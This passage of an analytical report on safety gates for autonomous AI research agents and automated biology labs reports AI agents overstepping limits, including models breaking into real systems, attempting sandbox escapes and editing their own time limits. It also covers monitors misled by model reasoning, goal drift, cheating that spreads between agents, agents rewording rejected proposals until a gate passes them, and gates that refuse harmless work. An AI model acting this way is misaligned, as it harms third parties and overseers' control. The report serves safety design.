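| Original example | 90% | 2% | 209 | 418 | 1 |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 1,009 | 2,017 | 0.5 |
| Very strict | 99% | 30% | 3,007 | 6,014 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 308 | 616 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 7,662 | 15,325 | 0 |

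Moving from the lenient gate to the original one takes about 150 more hours of work for each extra hazard caught. Moving from the original gate to the strict one takes about 3,200, which is well over a year of one person's work. That would be worthwhile for a hazard that could start a pandemic, but not for one that could only ruin some equipment. The threshold should therefore depend on how bad the worst plausible outcome is.

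The last two rows are rough comparisons because they treat every request in RefusalBench's highest-risk group as a hazard. They still show why a perfect catch rate means little by itself. A gate with Opus 4.7's refusal rates would need about 96 full-time reviewers. SafeScientist refused 90% of hazardous tasks, but the reviewer workload it would create can't be calculated because nobody measured its false alarms.

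The example is also optimistic in assuming that the human reviewer recognises all nine hazards. The disagreement among annotators in CyberDualEval makes that unlikely. Nobody knows the real proportion of hazardous proposals, which may be higher or lower for agents than for human scientists.

### Grades instead of yes or no

A yes-or-no gate treats a slightly doubtful proposal the same as an alarming one. With graded risk levels, reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each of the 209 flags and give only the most worrying third a full two-hour review. This would cut the monthly load from 418 hours to about 210, provided reviewers didn't dismiss any real hazards in the short review.

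Grades are hard to defend if reviewers can't agree on them, and two annotators in CyberDualEval chose different grades nearly half the time. Most of their disagreements were only one grade apart, which matters little if neighbouring grades lead to similar treatment, such as a short review by one person or by two. But they differed by more than one grade in about 13% of comparisons, so a second person should check any proposal whose worst outcome would be severe before anyone clears it.

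A simple checklist can still be useful when people discuss the answers. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web tool for life scientists, consists of yes-or-no questions that its designers wrote partly to stimulate discussion. An agent could complete the form in seconds and miss most of the benefit of discussing it.

### Topics that are always barred

With a list of barred topics, the reviewer doesn't have to judge the worst cases, because the agent may not pursue them however good its reasons sound. Seven models in RefusalBench refused every openly harmful request, so software can probably enforce a short, clear list quite well.

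A list of forbidden research can be both too broad and too narrow. A ban on the word "anthrax" would stop a historian of epidemics, and the list would miss new hazards, as older lists of regulated pathogens did. Developers can reduce both problems by listing outcomes instead of words, as the July 2026 policy does, and by sending everything else through the ordinary gate. Barring an agent from a topic needn't end the research, because a human scientist could still propose it to a committee.

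### Topics that need no review

A list of allowed topics can reduce the review load by letting the proposals it covers skip the gate. If it covered 8,000 of the 10,000 proposals, and all 10 hazards were among the remaining 2,000, the original gate would produce about 49 flags and 98 hours of review.

This estimate assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, which they probably aren't. Putting routine work on human proteins on an allowed list doesn't help a gate that already passes it. The benefit would be much greater for a gate like Opus 4.7, which refused most of the harmless protein requests. Weidener and colleagues identified those proteins with a fixed rule, using a public database and excluding any with a biosecurity warning. A laboratory could use a similar rule for its allowed list.

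A hazardous project might also fit under a harmless heading and escape human review. This is a serious risk with an agent, whose later experiments may have little to do with the heading. The list of allowed projects should therefore specify organisms and procedures rather than broad purposes such as "cancer research". Allowed projects could skip human review but still go through automatic checks, with people auditing a random sample. Auditing 1% of the 8,000 allowed proposals for two hours each would add 160 hours, more than it would take to review the other 2,000. A smaller sample or much shorter audits would save more time.

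### Verified access for biologists

Verifying users lets a provider relax its filters only for qualified people. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a platform for verified life scientists should have a different standard from a consumer chatbot. Anthropic says that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The company would presumably run such a programme for its own models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its five cases support the argument that providers need to know more about their users.

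The same cases show that credentials are a weak safeguard. The people involved were working scientists, some at credible or state-supported institutions, and a good biologist can do more harm than a novice. Verifying credentials also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and people can share or resell verified accounts.

A credential would tie each project to a person who can explain unusual work and who can lose access for a false answer. The reviewer could ask that person about a doubtful proposal instead of guessing from its wording. Anthropic also recommends keeping filters on the highest-risk content, so a credential would not give access to everything.

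Verifying who started a self-directed agent's work doesn't show whether the agent's next idea is safe. Any idea outside the limits agreed in advance should therefore go back to the ordinary gate, even when a qualified person is running the agent.

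## What has to be checked before an experiment reaches the real world?

Before an agent's experiment can affect anything outside the computer, someone should check that the agent has access only to the systems and equipment it needs, and that what it plans to make is acceptable. This gate should be the strictest because the damage may be permanent. So far, developers of automated laboratories have mostly checked whether an experiment will run correctly. The main US rule on dangerous DNA orders applies only to people who take federal research money.

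### What nobody can take back

An agent's experiment can do harm that can't be undone, such as letting an organism escape, releasing a chemical into a river, or taking data from another company's network, whereas a developer can delete a research idea without harming anyone.

A strict gate is also more practical at this point because fewer projects get this far. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 monthly proposals in the earlier example reach a laboratory. A person who spent two hours reading each one would need 400 hours, slightly less than the 418 hours needed to review the original gate's flags alone.

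Most laboratory work can be reversed until something is released, because a technician can still destroy a culture or neutralise a chemical in its container. But keeping a dangerous organism contained depends on people and equipment working properly every day, so it is safer to stop the experiment that would create it.

The argument works less well for hazards that are pure information. A new attack on encryption can do harm without any laboratory experiment, so a gate on laboratory experiments would not stop it. Once someone has copied information, it is also as hard to recall as an escaped virus. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for a strict gate wherever something leaves the developer's control, which for information happens through the network connection and publication. There is still some reason to be stricter about physical work, because a dangerous design usually needs another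 person to act on it, while an escaped organism doesn't.

### Limits that the agent could edit

*The AI Scientist* (2024), the first paper on Sakana AI's system, describes problems that arose when the system ran its own code with little isolation. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a copy of its work after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

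The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the system "went off the rails". But Chris Lu, a lead author of the paper, told the site that the team had limited each experiment to two hours and never mentioned the limit in the prompts, so the system treated the interruptions as bugs to work around. Its attempts to extend the limit failed.

Lu's explanation is plausible, and it strengthens the case for outside controls. An agent that doesn't want more freedom could still interfere with a safety limit if the limit looks like a fault in code the agent is supposed to fix.

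Telling the agent about its limits would have avoided some of this trouble. In *CodeScientist* (2025), the research agent's prompt includes a two-hour limit for each attempt, along with advice to use less data if it runs out of time and not to change what the experiment does. The experiment runs in a container, an isolated software environment, which ends the run at the limit whether or not the agent follows the advice.

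A limit set from outside can still leave the agent some freedom. The agent in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which runs studies with human participants, can adjust its own time limits up to a fixed ceiling. The system also checks the publisher and release history of any software package the agent requests. That check would have helped with The AI Scientist, which occasionally imported unfamiliar packages.

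The network connection is harder to restrict because a research agent needs to read papers and download data. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a sensible compromise in which, by default, the agent has network access while it installs software and collects data but loses it before the experiment starts. The system deletes the container when the experiment ends.

### Exercises with real victims

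In 2026, a missing boundary had much more serious results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the testing partner, which Anthropic had earlier named as Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

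- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
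- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

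Newer models behave better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested the models on ordinary software and data engineering tasks, which are closer to the work of a research agent. Mythos 5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models may have noticed that these tests were simulations, so the results are only a rough guide to how they would act with real systems. Even a 30% rate is far too high for a developer to rely on the model's judgement alone.

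Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The boundary therefore has to be outside the agent, in software or hardware the agent can't change, and it has to work whatever the agent believes about its situation. A research agent could similarly mistake a live laboratory instrument for a simulated one.

### More than one boundary

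Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to let the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

Partners must also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. This is a particular problem for research agents because many good research questions turn out to have no positive answer, and nobody can check that in advance. An agent therefore needs an acceptable way to report failure and stop.

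Isolation can fail even when nobody makes a configuration error. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Some work also can't be isolated. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic has since added a live monitor to its own evaluations. The monitor also acts as a gate, because it blocks an attempted escape before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

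The agent's explanations may also mislead a second layer. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reads records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

By contrast, the internal research model's actions looked much like a normal exercise, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A gate before a real experiment should probably assess the planned actions twice, once without the agent's reasoning and once with it, and stop the work if either assessment raises a concern.

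### AutoDNA

Yamada and colleagues suggest that The AI Scientist's approach could also work in automated chemistry laboratories. In biology, a laboratory called AutoDNA already connects AI agents to physical equipment. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026.

新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a system in which a user asks for an experiment in ordinary language and a central planning agent assigns the work to other agents. These agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the code and control the hardware. Another agent proposes hypotheses. The system describes each instrument to the agents as a few simple services, such as "transfer" and "mix" for a pipette. AutoDNA can coordinate more than 20 types of instrument this way, and it uses the results of one experiment to adjust the next.

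In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in 78 strands of DNA and read it back without error, which took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations. In another demonstration, it improved a method of making DNA with enzymes until the average yield per step reached 97.8%, comparable to the published results of human experts. It also detected African swine fever virus with a commercial test kit and confirmed a cancer mutation in a patient's sample.

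EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that human involvement was limited to equipment maintenance, such as restocking supplies. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, gives a longer list based on the paper's methods: people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, involved no manipulation of cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

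The users also chose the goals, so AutoDNA is not an agent with its own research agenda. But it does show that such an agent could hand over a plan and get a physical result more than a week later with little human help. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and coordinating laboratory work but still struggle with hands-on technique and unexpected physical problems. A well-equipped laboratory could remove an important obstacle by supplying much of the technique, at least for the procedures its robots can perform.

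Turner reports that Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worried about the lack of oversight. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he told *Nature*. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to monitor and pause experiments. His answer is reasonable, but somebody still has to add those safeguards.

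### Safe to run, and safe to make

AutoDNA runs its instrument code in a simulation before it uses the real equipment. The simulation tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and the positions of containers. In one experiment, it caught code that would have measured a sample before it was in the instrument.

This checks operational safety, which means avoiding spills, explosions and broken equipment. To prevent misuse, biosecurity requires someone to ask whether the laboratory should make the product at all. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, stressed this difference in a commentary on AutoDNA and called for screening experiments before anyone conducts them.

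The two checks differ in much the same way as IBC and IRE reviews. A plan to make a strain more drug-resistant could pass the operational check if all its volumes were correct, and a harmless experiment could fail it because it would overheat a machine.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used an operational check when they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. The Decoder reports that software tested whether each design was scientifically sound and whether the robots could carry it out. The project achieved a 27% higher yield from a method of making proteins without living cells. The same software would not be enough for a laboratory that accepted requests on any subject.

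Safety benchmarks are similarly divided. SafeScientist's instrument tasks measure operational safety, while the tests of refusals in biology involve no equipment. A good score on either would be weak evidence that an automated laboratory was safe. Turner wants tests of the complete system, in which an agent can act and testers check whether the screening stops prohibited experiments. He points to recent work by RAND, a research organisation, on agents that use biological tools.

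### Checkpoints on the way to the laboratory

A physical experiment needs materials, equipment and usually somebody's permission, and each of these offers a place for a check. Most of the checks cover only some laboratories:

| Checkpoint | What it can stop | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DNA suppliers | Orders for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, under the new US policy |
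| Benchtop DNA synthesisers | The same sequences, when a laboratory makes its own DNA | The same buyers |
| Cloud laboratories | Unsuitable customers or experiments | Mostly laboratories that choose to check |
| Stocks of pathogens and reagents | Work that needs materials the laboratory doesn't have | Anyone in the US who holds a pathogen or toxin on the federal select agent list; otherwise mainly the laboratory's own rules |
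| Equipment interlocks | Unsafe settings, whatever the experiment is for | Users of equipment that has them |
| Human sign-off | Anything the person recognises as dangerous | Laboratories that require it |

The rules on DNA are the most developed. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify: screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software.

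Screening DNA orders fills part of a gap in the July policy on dangerous research, which requires no check when an agent sends a finished design to a laboratory. If the design needs new DNA from a certified supplier, the supplier must screen the order even if nobody at the university has reviewed the agent's plan. But the supplier sees a sequence and a customer, and may know nothing about the experiment, so it could miss a dangerous project that uses a harmless sequence. New AI-designed sequences may also be hard to match to known hazards, and NTI wants NIST to test the screeners on such designs.

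An automated laboratory might make its own DNA instead of ordering it. Making DNA was one of the tasks that AutoDNA's agents carried out, for example. The policy therefore also covers benchtop synthesisers, which must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. However, the American policy doesn't cover a Chinese university, and a rule about purchased synthesisers might not cover a laboratory that developed its own.

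A researcher who commits a violation can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Private laboratories face no such penalty. Some suppliers may screen every customer anyway, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills with bipartisan support are pending in both chambers. Major American DNA companies have endorsed such legislation, which would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

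Cloud laboratories have no comparable rule. They could verify their customers as DNA suppliers do, but if a customer's agent picks its own experiments, the laboratory should also screen each experiment and record who authorised it.

Materials are simpler to control because an agent can only use what the laboratory has. In AutoDNA's long experiment, people refilled reagents when the system alerted them, which gave them a chance to question an unusual request. This gate is useful only if the person knows what the reagent is for. Many common reagents are used in both harmless and dangerous experiments, so the strictest controls should apply to pathogens, toxins and the few materials that a dangerous project can't easily replace.

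An interlock stops a machine from running in unsafe conditions. For example, it can keep a centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open. It works no matter how convincing the agent's reasons for running the machine are. But Zou notes that instruments from different manufacturers use different programming interfaces, and he argues that without a common standard, every automated laboratory may become a custom engineering project. Safety limits would then have to be rebuilt for each laboratory. Anthropic has begun previewing the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

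### What a person can realistically approve

In some systems, a person approves the agent's actions one at a time. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes one with a read-only mode, in which the agent can look at instruments and data but not change anything. In its other mode, the agent can run code that controls the instruments, but the experimenter must approve each request in a dialog box. A separate program scans the code for dangerous commands.

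Approving each operation suits an experimenter at the bench. But AutoDNA carried out an operation about every 64 seconds for eight and a half days, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. A person could instead approve the plan's organisms, sequences, reagents and maximum quantities in advance, and software could stop anything outside those limits. Operations that are each within the limits can still combine to cause harm, so the reviewer should consider what the complete plan would produce.

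What happens in the laboratory may also differ from the approved plan. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that make a biological experiment differ from its description in software. If a robot picks up the wrong sample, it is in effect running an experiment that the reviewer didn't approve.

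Automated laboratories have misjudged their products. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made dozens of new materials in days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that they corrected the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new. For hazardous work, the laboratory should confirm what it has made before the agent uses the product in another experiment.

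### The case for worrying about accidents

GovAI argues that discussions of AI and biology have focused on deliberate misuse and neglected accidents. Laboratory accidents have a long, well-documented history in both legitimate research and illegal weapons programmes. AI will let more people attempt advanced experiments, so the total number of accidents may rise even if each experiment becomes no more dangerous.

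The argument is especially relevant to agents that choose their own topics, because physical containment works the same way whether a human, an agent or nobody intended the hazard. Many precautions also guard against both deliberate misuse and accidents. For example, tracking dangerous materials makes theft harder and keeps untrained people away from them.

GovAI acknowledges that accidents are usually less serious than deliberate misuse, and it describes biosafety as a foundation for other defences, not a replacement for them.

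GovAI also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, and wants insurers, funders and investors to consider a laboratory's biosafety standards. A register would help because most of what outsiders know about misbehaving research agents comes from developers who chose to publish it. But the register would still depend on laboratories finding their own mistakes. Anthropic, for example, missed one of the four break-ins when it first searched about 141,000 records. That break-in happened in January, and the company found it in August while assembling records for METR.

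## How does an agent drift toward dangerous work, and what stops it?

An agent can drift because its objective rewards a hazardous property, because it seeks unexplored topics, because its results point toward danger, or because it loses track of its instructions. It may also reword a rejected idea until it passes a gate, or pick up a bad habit from another agent. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but mostly on trading, coding and office tasks. No published experiment appears to show an agent moving unaided from a harmless research topic to a hazardous one. The best protection is probably to compare the whole project regularly with the aim people approved, and to set limits the agent can't change.

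### An objective that rewards the hazard

For a 2021 conference, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, had to prepare a talk on how its technology could be misused. Its scientists changed the objective of their molecule generator to favour toxicity, and published the exercise in 2022. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), a couple of changes were enough for the program to produce deadly designs in under six hours. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the exercise as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

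The scientists did this deliberately, so it isn't an example of drift. But it shows that a useful research program can become dangerous when little changes except its objective.

A research agent could get a bad objective by accident. Suppose the microbiologist who studies antibiotic resistance scores her agent on the size of the effects it finds. The largest effects may come from the most resistant strains, so the agent's score would rise with each step toward the experiments she would least want it to run.

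### The search for something new

Some agents look for novelty instead of a high score on a fixed task. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people could control the creativity of such systems productively and predictably. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, express the problem mathematically. They consider an observer who has seen a system's outputs up to time *t* and tries to predict later ones. The system produces novelty if, for every later time *t′*, there is a still later time *t\** at which the observer's expected error is larger:

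E[error at *t′*] < E[error at *t\**]

Like this observer, a committee that approves an agent's first plan may judge the next few experiments correctly but have little idea what the agent will do a month later. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety approval can expire, because an acceptable output may not represent the risks of later ones.

The definition also requires the outputs to be learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts later ones better. A reviewer who returns regularly should therefore judge the next step better than one who saw only the beginning. But the definition describes an ideal system that never runs out of novelty, and an unpredictable result isn't necessarily dangerous.

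Current research agents are much less adventurous. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that agents' ideas stayed closer to the starting literature than later human work did, even when researchers asked for novel ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), separate runs on the same task levelled off at very different scores, and some runs appeared to spend much of their effort refining unproductive early ideas. A case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), describes an agent that became cautious after its first bold experiment failed and needed outside prompting to recover.

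These habits make an agent less likely to wander from a safe field into a hazardous one. They offer less protection if the project starts near a hazard, because small refinements could reach it. Developers are also trying to make agents explore more widely, and *Fork-and-Flush* presents a method for doing so.

### A result that points somewhere worse

Scientists often change direction when they get an unexpected result, and a good research agent should too. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses the term "research goal drift" for a series of reasonable steps that together abandon the original question. In its harmless example, an agent meant to study the theoretical limits of language models' reasoning ends up working on benchmarks for prompts.

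The paper proposes that the agent keep a record of the original question, its hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. Software would flag any new question that was too unlike the original. A slower check would then determine whether the evidence had shown that the original question was badly posed, or whether the agent was only following the direction of its recent searches.

This would help keep an agent on topic, but similarity is a poor measure of danger. The microbiologist's agent might move from asking why a drug fails to asking what would make it fail completely. Those questions are very similar, while a question about how doctors prescribe the drug would be less similar to the original but much safer. Strong evidence doesn't make a new direction safe either. The check would need a separate question about hazard.

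### Instructions that fade during a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first careful measurements of goal drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. In a simulated investment fund, they told agents to pursue either high profits or low carbon emissions, then showed them news and emails that favoured the other goal. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

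The main drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in suitable companies without this pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.20. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic statement, which told the agent that this was its only goal, reduced drift significantly. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites the range of 0.25 to 0.93 as evidence that research agents lose sight of their objectives, but those figures apply only to the plain statement.

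Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. This may matter for research, where an agent can spend days building a tool or a data set that was meant only to serve the main goal.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. The effect varied with the setting, and the evidence from a second simulation, set in an emergency room, was preliminary.

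A laboratory that uses a cheap model for routine work and a better one for difficult decisions should therefore be careful about what it passes to the better model. It might be best to pass on only the approved aim and the verified results, not the full conversation. Starting afresh may also help when people change the aim. In another test by Menon and colleagues, two models kept pursuing their old goal after the researchers had replaced it in the standing instructions.

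An agent can also lose an instruction when its software summarises its history. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long-running agents replace earlier text with a summary to make room. *Governance Decay* (2026) shows that this can silently remove a safety constraint. Sheth and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. The instruction disappeared when the software summarised the agent's history. The agent then began deleting the inbox, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

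*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studies agents that complete a task correctly but no longer follow an earlier safety constraint. It proposes storing the constraints separately and, when the agent resumes a task, putting the relevant ones back into the text the model reads. *Governance Decay* similarly recommends pinning constraints so that no summary can drop them. Either method would suit a research agent's list of forbidden topics.

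However, an agent may ignore a rule that is still there. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days each, and $3,000 to spend on the underlying model. The agents ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. A run with a different model and different agent software had nearly all the same problems. The study covered only two projects, and the broken rules were about procedure rather than safety, but the setting is much closer to real research than a trading simulation.

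### Habits that spread between agents

Research agents increasingly work in groups and build on each other's results. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads in such groups. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The rules forbade code written just to pass the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

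Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the shared record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

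Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

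Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

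Behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats, so this result may depend on the setting.

These experiments are only suggestive evidence about dangerous research. Copying a trick that passes a test is easier than adopting a new research topic, and a model may take a rule about tests less seriously than a ban on pathogens. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, a safety gate that mistakenly approves a hazardous idea could have a similar effect if other agents see the approval and treat it as a precedent. A developer who discovers the mistake should remove the idea from the shared archive, because relabelling it may not be enough.

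Agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools as they gain experience can also pass bad habits to their later versions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that these changes can make agents less safe, and that a model that trains itself can become less safe even when its training data contains nothing unsafe. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its owner noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later.

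*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-updating personal assistants with copies that couldn't update themselves. In one case, an agent took a tool that hid sensitive information by default and rewrote it to do so only on request. In the main results, the self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed ones failed none. The contrast is this large partly because the researchers searched for tasks that the fixed agent would pass and the updated one would fail. Across all the tasks they tried, the self-updating agents failed 32% and the fixed ones 24%, a real but much smaller difference. None of the tasks involved choosing a research topic.

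### Twenty tries at the same gate

Suppose a gate catches 95% of hazardous proposals, and an agent submits 20 versions of the same hazardous idea. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Hazardous proposals caught | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
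| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

An agent that treats a rejection as an ordinary failure will revise its proposal and try again, as it would with code that didn't run. It doesn't need to intend any deception. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behaviour when AI reviewers criticised their agents' papers. Over dozens of rounds, the agents mainly added caveats to their findings and kept the same weak research designs. Those reviews assessed quality, but an agent might respond to a safety gate the same way, by adding a paragraph about precautions to an unchanged experiment.

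The 64% figure assumes that the gate's decisions are independent. If the gate always gives the same answer to the same underlying idea, the chance of a miss stays at 5% however many times the agent tries. If the agent learns from each rejection which wording works better, the chance could be higher than 64%.

A memory of past rejections helps because the gate can recognise a reworded idea and reject it again. With perfect recognition, only the first try matters, and the risk stays at 5%. If the gate recognises 90% of the reworded versions, each later try has a 0.5% chance of success, and the total risk over 20 tries is about 14%. At 50% recognition, it is 41%. Limiting the agent to three tries without memory also gives a risk of about 14%. Combining the limit with 90% recognition lowers the risk to about 6%.

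The memory has to compare the substance of proposals, such as the organism, procedure and expected result, because the wording changes when an idea is resubmitted. It should also cover every agent in the group, or a second agent could submit a rejected idea as new. Vaid's results suggest hiding rejected ideas from the agents, although he has not yet tested whether that prevents copying.

A gate that remembers rejected ideas would keep blocking harmless ones it rejected by mistake, as well as ones the agent has since made safer. A sensible compromise is to send the second version of a rejected idea to a person, along with the first version and the reason for the rejection.

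### How SciTrace keeps track of risk

SafeScientist checks each stage of a project separately, so the experiment stage may know nothing of a warning about the original idea. Swaminathan and colleagues designed SciTrace to carry such warnings forward. It divides a project into thinking of an idea, experimenting, writing and reviewing, and works as follows:

1. At each stage, a language model reads the current work, all the warnings so far, and any safety checks it used earlier in the session for similar actions.
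2. The model rates the work as safe, low-risk, warning, high-risk or block. It also recommends whether to proceed, modify the work, flag it or stop.
3. SciTrace adds the rating to a cumulative record. The project's overall level is the highest rating so far, and it rises one more step when certain types of risk occur together, such as dual-use research and the synthesis of hazardous materials.
4. Before every tool call, the model judges whether the research request is harmful, whether this call and all the earlier ones form a dangerous sequence, and whether the call is unsafe by itself.
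5. SciTrace allows, modifies or blocks the call. If it doesn't allow the call, the model suggests a safer alternative, and the warning goes into the record.

SciTrace gives each tool call a score. A harmful request adds 0.4, a dangerous sequence adds 0.4, and the call itself adds 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how unsafe it is. SciTrace allows calls that score below 0.4, modifies those that score from 0.4 to 0.5, and blocks those that score higher.

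With these weights, SciTrace would not block a pure case of drift, in which the original request is harmless and each call is safe by itself, but the sequence is dangerous. The sequence would score exactly 0.4, so SciTrace would only modify the next call. In one biology example, a series of routine searches and analyses added up to a detailed study of drug resistance in a dangerous bacterium. SciTrace steered the agent to a harmless laboratory strain. That is a good outcome if the agent accepts the substitute, but a developer might prefer to stop the project until a person has reviewed it.

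The cumulative record sets the overall risk level at the highest single rating, so ten low-risk steps still count as low-risk unless the types of risk combine or the model raises its rating after reading the history. But an early warning never fades, so one false alarm can affect the rest of the project.

### What the SciTrace tests found

Swaminathan and colleagues tested the two main parts of SciTrace separately by adding them to SafeScientist, using the Qwen model:

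| System | Safety score (out of 5) | Tasks refused | Safe tool calls |
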